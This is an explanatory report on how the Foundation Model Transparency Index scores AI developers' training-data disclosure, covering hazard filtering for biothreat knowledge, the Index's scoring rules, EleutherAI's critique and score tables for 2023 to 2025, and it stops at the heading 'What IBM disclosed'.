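# Transparency scores for training data in open-weight AI models, and what they say about hazard filtering

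## Training-data disclosure, its raters and the developers they cover

A transparency score for an AI developer measures how much the developer has made public about how it builds and distributes its models. The main example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("the Index"), which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023 and repeated in May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition scores a set of companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. About a third of the indicators form the upstream domain, which covers the data, labour, computing power and code that go into a model.

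Suppose a government department is considering a model that anyone can download, and its developer scored 32 out of 100 for transparency. The department wants to know what the model was trained on, and whether the developer removed material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The score is fairly direct evidence of how much the developer has disclosed about its data, but much weaker evidence of whether it removed dangerous material. Explaining why requires a few definitions, because developers and raters use several key terms loosely.

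### Pretraining data and open models

Pretraining data is the text and other material a model learns from before its developer tunes it for use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the first stage of building a modern AI system, and often the one that uses the most computation and data. There is too much material for people to read, since even a research model that is small by current standards may learn from 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers therefore choose sources and filter them with software, and they decide, within the law, how much to publish about those choices.

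An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term fairly strictly, requiring the developer to provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input, but not the training data. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) says explicitly that the label implies nothing about whether a model's training data, training code or filtering procedures meet an open-source standard.

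A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. *Instella* (2025) gives the example of OLMo, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (AI2), and contrasts it with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which are open-weight only. An outsider can check a claim about OLMo's training data against the data itself, but has only Meta's description of Llama's.

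The phrase "open source" obscures the difference between releasing a model's weights and disclosing its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open-source AI, asks for a detailed account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none supplied such an account. Critics call claiming the reputation of openness without the substance "open-washing", a term that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) takes up. In practice, "open" usually means only that a model's weights can be downloaded, and the Index uses the word that way too.

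### Filtering for quality, for harmful content and for hazards

Developers remove material from pretraining data for at least three reasons, so a developer that says only that it "filtered" its data could mean any of them.

Quality filtering removes material that wastes computation or makes the model worse. The standard example is removing duplicates. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites experiments in which this made models repeat less of their training text word for word and reduced the overlap between training data and evaluation tests.

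Harmful-content filtering removes offensive or illegal material, such as hate speech, pornography or child abuse imagery. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case. The developer of Beam, a language model, ran automated filters over the corpus to remove "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. Nothing in this description indicates that the filters cover weapons, though a reader who saw only that Beam's developer filters its pretraining data for safety could easily assume they do.

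Hazard filtering takes out material that could teach a model a dangerous capability. The fullest public example comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text close to biothreat knowledge. Their pipeline has two stages:

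- Software checks every document against a list of key terms, which the team extracted with a language model from 24,453 documents in an existing biosecurity dataset. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in. That clears more than 90 per cent of the corpus cheaply.
- A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a set threshold go.

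The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the term list had caught, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. Models trained on the filtered data did poorly on questions about biothreat-related knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text.

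Some developers of biological sequence models also filter hazardous data out of their training sets. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

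The three filters catch different things. A well-written paper on how to alter a virus appears once in the corpus, contains nothing offensive and looks like excellent training material, so a quality filter and a pornography filter would both let it through. The terms used for filtering don't reliably separate these categories. The *Singapore Consensus* puts child abuse material and bioweapon protocols together under "harmful content", while the Beam report lists the removal of duplicates among its safety measures, on the ground that duplicates encourage memorisation. The only safe way to tell the filters apart is to check what specific material a developer removed, whatever it called the filter.

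Hazard filtering matters most where the weights are public, because the developer cannot recall a downloaded model and users can train away its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most durable defences available, arguing that a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never acquired. The framework also warns that a filtered model can still use dangerous information someone gives it, for instance through a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues also found. It adds that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capability, so even a careful developer is partly guessing about what to remove.

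### Disclosure, openness and assurance

Disclosure is what a developer has stated publicly. Openness is what it has released for others to use and inspect. Assurance is evidence that lets an outsider rely on a safety claim without trusting the developer's word. A developer can have one of these without the others, though the three tend to go together.

A developer can be transparent without releasing its model's weights. The company Writer offers its Palmyra X5 model only through an API, a paid connection to the developer's servers, and still ranked among the top three in 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their weights but ranked in the bottom half. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, concludes that openness correlates with transparency but is not sufficient for it.

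Even fully open releases can leave gaps in disclosure. Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the Index's 2025 indicators to 41 model releases, 14 of which they classed as open source or reproducible. All 14 came with training code and with data described well enough to replicate, yet none met the requirement to report the mix of languages in the corpus. A researcher could presumably download the data and measure the mix, but that takes work and produces the researcher's own estimate, while the indicator requires a statement from the developer.

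A score on one of the Index's indicators is weak evidence of what a developer actually does. Islam and Zaman stress that a zero means the developer disclosed too little to earn the point, and the developer may well have done the thing in question without writing it up. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard for what developers disclose after a model is in use, carries the same warning about its own low scores. A point earned is weak evidence too, because it rests on the developer's own statement, and under the 2023 rules even a plain statement that the developer does *not* do something generally earned the point.

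*Deep Ignorance* provides an example of stronger evidence. O'Brien and colleagues released the training data, the filtering code and the finished models, so a sceptic can search the data for what the filter missed, or attack the models to see whether they regain the knowledge the filter was meant to exclude. Other groups have done part of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open datasets whose makers published the pipelines that produced them. A published pipeline lets outsiders see what the makers tried to remove, but they need to run tests to find out whether the makers succeeded.

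### The raters

The Index rates companies on what they disclose at every stage of a model, from data to downstream use. Openness ratings, such as Mozilla's comparison, check which components a developer has released and on what terms. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and a newer group of outside graders assesses how well the published summaries meet that requirement.

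Some projects fall between these families. Islam and Zaman apply the Index's questions to individual releases, including many that the Index never scored. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, graded 39 models against 21 documentation criteria based on the AI Act. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest. The criteria cover documentation in general, so a high score does not reflect the training-data summary alone.

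### Which models the Index has scored

The Index gives each company one score per edition, based on a single flagship model. In 2023 the Index team chose the flagship for its prominence or capability. Since 2024 participating companies have chosen their own, under guidance to weigh the resources spent, the model's capabilities and its effect on society. The table below follows the lists in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). "Open" means downloadable weights, and a dash means no score.

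| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 (open) | Llama 2 70B (open) | Llama 4 (open) |
| Hugging Face, with partners | BLOOMZ, from BigScience (open, with data) | StarCoder, from BigCode (open) | – |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 (open, with data) | Stable Video Diffusion (open) | – |
| Mistral | – | Mistral 7B (open) | Mistral Medium 3 (closed) |
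| Microsoft | – | Phi-2 (open) | – |
| Adept | – | Fuyu-8B (open) | – |
| IBM | – | Granite (closed) | Granite 3.3 (open) |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 (closed) | Jurassic-2 (closed) | Jamba-1.6 (open) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | DeepSeek-R1 (open) |
| Alibaba | – | – | Qwen 3 (open) |
| Amazon | Titan Text (closed) | Titan Text Express (closed) | Nova Premier (closed) |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (closed) | Claude 3 (closed) | Claude 4 (closed) |
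| Google | PaLM 2 (closed) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (closed) | Gemini 2.5 (closed) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (closed) | GPT-4 (closed) | o3 (closed) |
| Writer | – | Palmyra-X (closed) | Palmyra X5 (closed) |
| Cohere | Command (closed) | – | – |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 (closed) | – | – |
| Aleph Alpha | – | Luminous Supreme (closed) | – |
| Midjourney | – | – | Midjourney V7 (closed) |
| xAI | – | – | Grok 3 (closed) |
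| AI2 | – | – | – |

Meta is the only company with an open-weight flagship in all three editions, and its model in the first two was Llama 2. The Llama 3 generation fell between editions and has no Index score. A neighbouring release's score would be a poor substitute, since Islam and Zaman found that pretraining disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same model family and rose in only six. A growing number of recent models also have no score, because the 2025 edition assessed each company's flagship as of May 2025. DeepSeek's score is for R1 and does not apply to its later V3.2 or V4 models.

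Mistral's row needs the most care to interpret. The company became known for its downloadable models, and the 2024 edition scored one of them, Mistral 7B. The 2025 edition scored Medium 3, which customers can reach only through an API, so Mistral's latest score doesn't apply to its open-weight models. IBM and AI21 Labs moved the other way, from closed flagships in 2024 to open ones in 2025.

BigScience appears only indirectly, through the 2023 score for Hugging Face. It was an open research collaboration that Hugging Face started and led from May 2021 to May 2022, and it produced the multilingual model BLOOM and its tuned version BLOOMZ. The 2023 edition was meant to cover established companies that could be followed over time, so it scored Hugging Face, with BLOOMZ as the flagship model. In 2024 the Hugging Face entry switched to StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, a separate collaboration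 supported by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The two Hugging Face scores are therefore for different models from different projects, and BigScience has no later score.

Some companies are absent by choice. For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies, and seven, including Meta, agreed to write a transparency report, which answers all 100 indicators for one developer. Microsoft and Cohere declined, and Stability AI did not reply. The team itself wrote reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

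AI2 is missing for a different reason. Wan and colleagues say they exclude developers that are not companies, such as non-profit and academic groups, because their practices differ from those of profit-seeking firms. The 2023 edition also covered only companies, and AI2 was not among the 19 developers the team approached for 2024. The developer of one of the best-documented families of open models therefore has no Index score, and its absence is not a judgement on its disclosure. Readers have to turn to other raters for AI2, including Islam and Zaman, whose audit covers three generations of OLMo.

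## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points

The Index team gives a developer either one point or none for each indicator, then adds up the points. The meaning of the total therefore depends on which indicators the team chose and how strictly it judged the developer's answers.

### From questions to published scores

The team first chooses the indicators. For 2023, Bommasani and colleagues drew them from research papers and public debate, consulted outside researchers, and settled on 32 upstream indicators, 33 about the model and 35 about its distribution and use. The team used the same list in 2024 and replaced most of it in 2025. Wan and colleagues count 55 new indicators, 36 reworked ones and nine unchanged. An advisory board and three outside reviewers checked the new list. One reviewer, Nathan Lambert, had written a long critique of the first edition with three co-authors.

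The team then chooses developers. In 2023 it looked for influential models and a varied group of established companies. It didn't need their cooperation, because it scored public documents. Since 2024 it has asked companies to take part. Fourteen of the 19 it contacted in 2024 did so, and seven did in 2025. Of the companies that declined in 2025, one did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this sort of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, and another said its team was too busy.

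The team has changed how it gathers information with each edition. In 2023 it followed a fixed search protocol and counted only what developers themselves had made public by 15 September. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never published, which they did for an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 participating companies had four weeks to write a report, with up to two more on request. The team wrote the reports for six companies itself, using information from company websites, code repositories, research papers and model cards (short documents in which developers describe their models). An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 ran the same search in parallel.

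People on the team decided every score, but the agent was useful overall. On average, it found extra material on 13 indicators per company and missed material on eight. It did worse on the upstream indicators, where it found extra material on only 0.5 indicators per company and missed material on 2.83. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts tend to be deep inside a few long documents.

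Two team members independently score each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. They agreed on 85.2 per cent of scores in 2023, 85.3 per cent in 2024 and 89.4 per cent in 2025. When they disagree, they discuss the indicator until they settle on one score.

These rates slightly overstate the scorers' reliability, because two people choosing between 1 and 0 will often agree by chance. If both gave out 37 points in every 100 at random (the average total in 2023), they would still agree about 53 per cent of the time. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for 2023, which researchers conventionally call substantial. Even the 2025 rate left 138 disagreements in 1,300 decisions, or nearly 11 per company, so a gap of two or three points between companies is small by comparison.

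Companies then see their draft scores and can respond. In 2023 they had two working weeks and could cite only information that was already public at the cut-off date. Eight of the ten companies contested some scores, 8.75 each on average, and gained an average of 1.25 points. In 2025 companies had a week for a first reply, and many then exchanged long emails with the team or met with it. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to a final score of 66.

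Most of those changes came from the companies, though a few came from the team making its own marking more consistent. If the average covers all 13 companies, the mean draft score was about 31, and roughly a quarter of the final mean of 40.69 came from this exchange. The team wants companies to disclose more, and some of them did, so this isn't a flaw in itself. But it means that a score partly measures how much a company engaged with the team.

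The team sends each company its finished report for a last check, then releases the reports with every answer, score and reason. The 2025 cycle ran from January, when work on the indicators began, to the release in December.

### The data indicators of 2023 and 2024

In the first two editions, 21 of the 32 upstream indicators concerned data or the people who produce it:

- **Data (10):** data size, data sources, data creators, data source selection, data curation, data augmentation, harmful data filtration, copyrighted data, data licence, and personal information in data.
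- **Data labour (7):** use of human labour, employment of data labourers, their geographic distribution, wages, instructions for creating data, labour protections, and third-party partners.
- **Data access (2):** whether outsiders can query the data, and whether they can get at it directly.
- **Data mitigations (2):** steps to limit personal information in the data, and steps to limit copyrighted material.

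Several of these indicators covered all the data behind a model. For instance, a developer had to disclose the copyright status of everything it had used to earn the point for copyrighted data. In 2023 no company earned that point, or the points for data creators, data licence and copyright mitigations. An indicator that every company fails cannot distinguish a fairly open developer from a secretive one, which was one reason for the rewrite.

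### The 20 data indicators of 2025

The 2025 list has 12 indicators on how the developer acquired its data, three on how it processed the data and five on the data's properties. The table below combines the list in Wan and colleagues with the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, one of the 13 company reports. "Top five" means the five largest sources by volume.

| Group | Indicator | What earns the point |
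|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Data acquisition methods | Saying which of seven methods the developer used |
| Acquisition | Public datasets | Top five sources of publicly available datasets |
| Acquisition | Crawling | The web crawler's name and how websites can opt out |
| Acquisition | Usage data used in training | Top five of the developer's own products that supplied user data |
| Acquisition | Notice of usage data | How users of those products learn about this |
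| Acquisition | Licensed data sources | Top five licensors |
| Acquisition | Licensed data compensation | How the developer pays them, or a statement that contracts forbid saying |
| Acquisition | New human-generated data sources | Top five suppliers of data that people made for this model |
| Acquisition | Instructions for data generation | The instructions those suppliers received |
| Acquisition | Data labourer practices | Pay, main countries and labour protections, or a statement that the developer does not know |
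| Acquisition | Synthetic data sources | Top five models or other machine sources |
| Acquisition | Synthetic data purpose | The main purpose of data from each source |
| Processing | Data processing methods | Every method that substantively changes the content |
| Processing | Data processing purpose | The main purpose of each method |
| Processing | Data processing techniques | How the developer carries out each method |
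| Properties | Data size | The amount of each type of data, such as text or images |
| Properties | Data language composition | Each language with at least 1 per cent of the data, its share, and how the developer identified it |
| Properties | Data domain composition | Shares of the main domains, such as news or code |
| Properties | External data access | The name of a financially independent party with direct access |
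| Properties | Data replicability | Full lists of the public data and the data available from third parties, and where to get them |

Harmful data filtration no longer has an indicator of its own, and filtering now comes under the three processing indicators.

### Rules that changed in 2025

The first change limits the answer to the top five, so a developer with hundreds of licensing deals can earn the point for licensed sources by naming the five largest. The team was lenient about how developers ranked them. This lets a big company answer the question. But the ranking is by volume, so a developer can earn the point without naming a small collection of specialised papers, even if the model learned a lot from it.

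The team also raised its standards. Wan and colleagues give the example of the indicator on model capabilities, where a developer could once earn a point with a description as broad as "text generation" but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Among the data indicators, the team split the one on sources into two, on languages and on domains. Both require figures, so "mostly English web text" would not earn either point.

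A developer that lacks a fact because it depends on another party for it can still earn the point by saying so and naming that party. For example, a company that rents computing power may not know how much energy its supplier used. The team will also generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about that obligation.

The data indicators follow the same approach. A developer can earn the point for licensed data compensation without revealing any payment, and the point for data labourer practices by admitting that it does not know what they are. That admission is useful, but most people would not expect it to earn a point for pay and working conditions. The only way to tell what a company disclosed to earn a point is to read its report.

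### One indicator, followed through

Meta's answer on data acquisition methods shows how the scoring works in practice. The question is: "What methods does the developer use to acquire data used to build the model?" In the notes the team lists seven possibilities:

1. acquiring existing public datasets
2. crawling the web
3. using data from the developer's own products
4. licensing data from others
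5. having people create or annotate new data
6. generating data with models
7. anything else

Meta took its answer from the Llama 4 model card. The company said it had used publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products and services, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with its chatbot, Meta AI.

The scorers said they gave Meta the point because it acquires training data through public datasets, crawling, licensing and usage data from its products.

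That is a generous reading. Meta mentioned only "publicly available" data, which the scorers seem to have taken to cover both existing datasets and crawling. Meta did name its crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, in answer to a separate question, which gives their reading some support. Meta's answer also leaves out data made by people and data generated by models. In the team's example answer, the imaginary developer states that people create no new data for it. Meta made no such statement, and it disclosed nothing on the later indicators about human-made and synthetic data. A reader who sees only the score of 1 can't tell whether Meta used neither kind or chose not to mention them.

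Meta reused the same model-card passage for other questions. Meta earned no point for public datasets, because the passage does not name any, but earned the point for usage data because it names three Meta products. For data size, Meta used a fuller version with token counts, about 40 trillion for one Llama 4 model and 22 trillion for another. This earned the point, although the notes require a breakdown by type of data and Meta gave only totals.

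The scorers were stricter about computing power. Meta reported 7.38 million hours of processor time but got no point, because the notes require a count of arithmetic operations. Two careful people could easily have disagreed about Meta's data size, and many of the 138 disagreements were presumably over similar cases.

### EleutherAI's critique and the case of BLOOMZ

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published the fullest criticism of the method, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, in the month the Index first appeared. EleutherAI also published it on its blog. They mainly argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product and presents the result as the transparency of a model.

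Their main example was BLOOMZ, the BigScience model for which the Index scored Hugging Face in 2023. EleutherAI published its own line-by-line scoring, which gives BLOOMZ 85 per cent. The official total was a little below Meta's 54. The critique explains the gap in three ways:

- **Missed documents.** The scorers recorded that BLOOMZ's makers had not disclosed who owned the computing hardware. EleutherAI says this was in the BLOOMZ paper, which the documentation links to at the start. It says the same of details about the training data, which the model card links to.
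- **Licence terms.** BLOOMZ lost points for having no published list of prohibited users or restricted model behaviours, though EleutherAI says its licence covers both. It counts at least seven points wrongly lost in this area.
- **Questions that do not fit.** EleutherAI found more than ten that make little sense for a model people download and run themselves. Hugging Face cannot know how many people BLOOMZ affects, for example, and monitoring its users to find out would be a breach of trust.

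EleutherAI also objected to the choice of BLOOMZ. It considers BigScience's real flagship to be BLOOM, which the project built to demonstrate transparent development. It adds that only four of BLOOMZ's 19 authors were from Hugging Face.

The complaint about missed documents is the most serious, because it concerns whether the Index followed its own standard. Under the 2023 rules, a developer earned a point if its documentation stated the information or explicitly pointed to it. If the links were where EleutherAI says they were, some of BLOOMZ's zeros were mistakes. Hugging Face contested some scores before publication, so the Index team may have already considered and rejected part of this complaint.

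The complaint about unsuitable questions is a disagreement about the index's purpose. Bommasani and colleagues say they deliberately included deployment because it is where AI affects society most directly. In their view, an open developer can be fully transparent by stating clearly what it does and does not monitor. The 85 per cent figure comes from critics with a stake in the result, who say openly that they worked on BLOOMZ or belong to institutions that did.

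The Index team does not seem to have published a separate reply. EleutherAI quotes some of the team's answers from correspondence, and later editions of the Index addressed several of the complaints. In 2024, companies began writing their own reports, which made the team less likely to overlook a document. EleutherAI had also complained that developers who rent computing power may be unable to learn their energy use. The 2025 rule on missing information covers that case, though Wan and colleagues credit the rule partly to conversations with companies. The team also dropped an indicator on government inquiries that EleutherAI had called unfair. It kept one on detecting machine-generated content, despite EleutherAI's objection that no reliable method existed for text.

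### Equal weights

In 2023 the index gave a developer one point out of 100 for making its model's weights fully available and up to two for giving outsiders access to its training data. EleutherAI calls these the two most fundamental questions of transparency, because without weights and data outsiders have to trust much of what a developer reports. It estimated that a developer that prioritized open data, models and evaluations could score as low as 30. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had declined to reveal the model's architecture, training data or training method.

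The Index team replied in correspondence that releasing weights earns credit on six indicators, including the change log and the policy for retiring old versions. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though OpenAI had not released its weights. EleutherAI is right that releasing weights added only one point beyond what a closed developer could earn.

Bommasani and colleagues defend yes-or-no scoring because it leaves less room for subjective judgement, and they argue that splitting a complex topic into several narrow questions recovers some of the lost detail. EleutherAI responds that splitting a topic also changes its weight. For instance, queryable and direct data access are two levels of the same thing, so counting both gives it double weight. In their discussion of limitations, Bommasani and colleagues admit that a developer who barely crosses the threshold gets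 the same point as one who discloses far more. They do not argue there for giving every indicator the same weight.

The 2025 edition still gives every indicator equal weight, so naming a web crawler earns as much as describing the training data well enough for an outsider to reassemble it. A developer could fail all 20 data indicators and still score 80 out of 100. Any other weights would also be a judgement, and equal weights are at least easy to understand. The team publishes the score for each indicator, so a reader who cares about training data can ignore the total and add up the points for the 20 data indicators.

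### Credit for effort in reporting

EleutherAI called the Index mostly a "pay-to-win game" because a company could raise its score by hiring people to write a paragraph for each indicator, even if readers learned little from the result. Small research groups can't afford to do this. EleutherAI also objected that researchers lost points for not denying things nobody would suspect them of. BLOOMZ missed seven of about ten points on user data, although its makers run no service that collects any. The Index authors replied that they would award points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee every such denial.

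Bommasani and colleagues had conceded much of this in the 2023 paper. They warned that developers might gain points by explaining why they withhold information, or by adding minor details on easy indicators, and they described their scoring as generous. To show how disclosure differs from conduct, they explained that a developer would earn the wage point for disclosing that it paid data workers one cent an hour, but not for paying $20 an hour without disclosing it. They advised using the Index alongside other measures of how a company behaves.

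In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues say that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in", and who writes the report also makes a difference. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the Index's history, and they note that almost all of its answers follow the format of the example answers the team had supplied. Copying the format is harmless and makes answers easier to compare, but it suggests that a company willing to work through the template has an advantage.

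Developers can earn fewer points on the data indicators through effort alone than EleutherAI feared, at least under the 2025 rules. A developer gets the point for language composition only if it publishes the percentages. EleutherAI's objection applies most to indicators where a developer can give an explanation instead of disclosing the fact, such as payments for licensed data.

### The authors' ties to companies

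The Index team publishes conflict-of-interest statements and says it takes a deliberately broad view of what counts. In 2023 four of the eight authors declared ties:

- Percy Liang had been a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12 and a consultant to Microsoft until May 2023, and had co-founded Together AI, a company the Index has not scored.
- Sayash Kapoor had worked at Meta until December 2020.
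- Shayne Longpre had been a student researcher at Google in 2022, contributed to the AI company Cohere's volunteer research organisation, and had worked on BLOOM as part of BigScience.
- Rishi Bommasani had contributed to BigScience's work on data governance and was one of more than 350 authors of the BLOOM paper, which the team often cited when it scored BLOOMZ.

The BigScience ties bear most directly on a score, because two authors had helped build the model from which BLOOMZ derives. Others who worked on BLOOMZ complained that its score was far too low, whereas bias from these ties would be expected to raise it.

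The 2025 statement adds that Longpre had a second Google internship in 2024 and that Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final before he joined, that he had no further part in the project, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Their timeline gives only a range, September to December 2025, for finalising the scores, writing the paper and releasing the results.

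The Stanford centre that runs the Index, and the institute it belongs to, also have relationships with many of the companies scored in 2025, including partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that these did not affect the method, the scoring or the results. Nothing in the published record contradicts them, but some readers will want to check because IBM scored 95. They can compare IBM's published answers with the scoring notes for each indicator, which would test the scoring but not the choice of indicators.

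## What open-weight developers scored on training data, 2023 to 2025

A developer's total on the Index is a poor guide to what it disclosed about its training data. In 2025 AI21 Labs scored 66 out of 100 but earned no points for the size, languages or subject matter of its data, while Meta scored 31 and earned the point for size. The Index team also publishes results by topic, as percentages of the indicators in each group. Some groups are very small, so these percentages are easier to interpret when converted back into points. For example, a score of 20 per cent on data properties in 2025 means the developer earned one of the five available points.

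### 2023: six data points for BLOOMZ, four for Llama 2

Bommasani and colleagues scored ten companies in the first edition. Their breakdown covers the ten indicators on data and the seven on data labour, but not the four on data access and data mitigations.

| Developer | Flagship model | Data (of 10) | Data labour (of 7) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 (open) | 4 | 2 | 54 |
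| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ (open, with data) | 6 | 6 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (closed) | 2 | 1 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 (open, with data) | 4 | 1 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 (closed) | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (closed) | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command (closed) | 2 | 0 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 (closed) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 (closed) | 0 | 0 | 21 |
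| Amazon | Titan Text (closed) | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The companies averaged two out of ten points for data. Hugging Face scored highest, with six. Three points went to no company, so Hugging Face missed only one of the other seven. Its score should be higher if EleutherAI is right that the scorers overlooked some of BLOOMZ's data documentation.

Meta still scored one point higher than Hugging Face overall, despite earning half as many points on data and labour (six against 12). It made up the difference mainly on computing power, risks and steps to reduce them, where it earned 11 points and Hugging Face earned one. A ranking based only on training data would have put Hugging Face well ahead.

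Stability AI and Meta each earned four points on the ten data indicators, although Stability AI had released the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 and Meta had not released Llama 2's. These indicators cover what a developer states about its data, while two separate access indicators give credit for letting people examine it. The equal data scores therefore do not reflect a large practical difference. Researchers could check Stability AI's data for anything the company had not documented, whereas Llama 2's users had to rely on what Meta told them.

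In this edition, the three open developers averaged 4.7 points on data, far more than the seven closed developers, which averaged 0.9. Across the whole upstream domain, which also covers computing power and training methods, Bommasani and colleagues give averages of 53 per cent for open developers and 9 per cent for closed ones, or about 17 points and three points. AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon earned no upstream points.

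### 2024: StarCoder and everyone else

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) reports that Hugging Face earned all 32 upstream points for StarCoder, its 2024 entry. These include the points for data creators, copyright status and licences, which no developer had earned seven months earlier. StarCoder was trained mostly on code, which probably helped. Public code repositories often carry an explicit licence, unlike most web pages, so the developer of a code model can more easily state what it was entitled to use.

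The other 13 developers disclosed much less. The average score on the ten data indicators rose from 2.0 points to about 3.4, but it was just under 3 without StarCoder. Only three developers scored 6 or more.

The average score for data access was 7 per cent. With two indicators and 14 developers, 28 points were available, so 7 per cent is two points, both of which went to StarCoder. Every other developer scored zero, including Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI, which had all released their models' weights. Stability AI released its new flagship, Stable Video Diffusion, without its training data.

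The totals look healthier than these data scores:

| Open-weight flagship | Total | Closed flagship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and partners (StarCoder) | 85 | AI21 Labs | 75 |
| Microsoft | 62 | Aleph Alpha | 75 |
| Meta | 60 | IBM | 64 |
| Stability AI | 58 | Writer | 56 |
| Mistral | 55 | Anthropic | 51 |
| Adept | 33 | OpenAI | 49 |
| | | Google | 47 |
| | | Amazon | 41 |

In 2024, IBM disclosed more about how it built its flagship model than Mistral did, even though Mistral's was open and IBM's was closed. IBM scored 22 upstream points that year, against 15 each for Meta and Mistral, as calculated from the changes between 2024 and 2025 that Wan and colleagues report. Not all of these points concern data, but they show that open models did not always come with more information about how they were built.

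Companies had disclosed much more about data labour since the first edition, though several reported that they used none. They disclosed much less about the legal status of their data. Stanford CRFM (2024) lists copyright, licences and personal information among the areas with "no real headway" in its summary of the 2024 results. Anyone asking whether a model was trained on pirated books or people's private details would have learned little more from most developers in May 2024 than in October 2023.

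### 2025: one company with every data point

The table gives each company's points for data acquisition and data properties beside its total.

| Developer | Weights | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open | 12 | 5 | 95 |
| Writer | closed | 7 | 2 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | open | 11 | 0 | 66 |
| Anthropic | closed | 3 | 0 | 46 |
| Google | closed | 4 | 0 | 41 |
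| Amazon | closed | 2 | 0 | 39 |
| OpenAI | closed | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | open | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Meta | open | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| Alibaba | open | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Mistral | closed | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | closed | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| xAI | closed | 0 | 0 | 14 |

On processing, IBM earned all three points, and Meta and Mistral earned none. Their total scores for data were 20 out of 20 for IBM, five for Meta and zero for Mistral.

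Wan and colleagues give two different totals for Meta, 31 and 28, and two for Anthropic, 46 and 43. The higher figures are correct. The 13 totals in the table add up to 529, which gives the published mean of 40.69, and using either lower figure would give a different mean. Meta's points by topic also add up to 31. The lower figures are presumably left over from a draft, as are the averages in one passage for the two groups of open developers. That passage gives 82.5 for IBM and AI21 Labs and 25.3 for the other three, but the final totals give 80.5 and 29.7.

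Data properties was the lowest-scoring group in the edition, and eight of the 13 companies earned nothing for it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned one point each, for disclosing roughly how much data went into Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. They did not disclose enough about the data's languages or subjects to earn points for those, and an outsider could not reassemble the data from what they published.

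### What IBM disclosed

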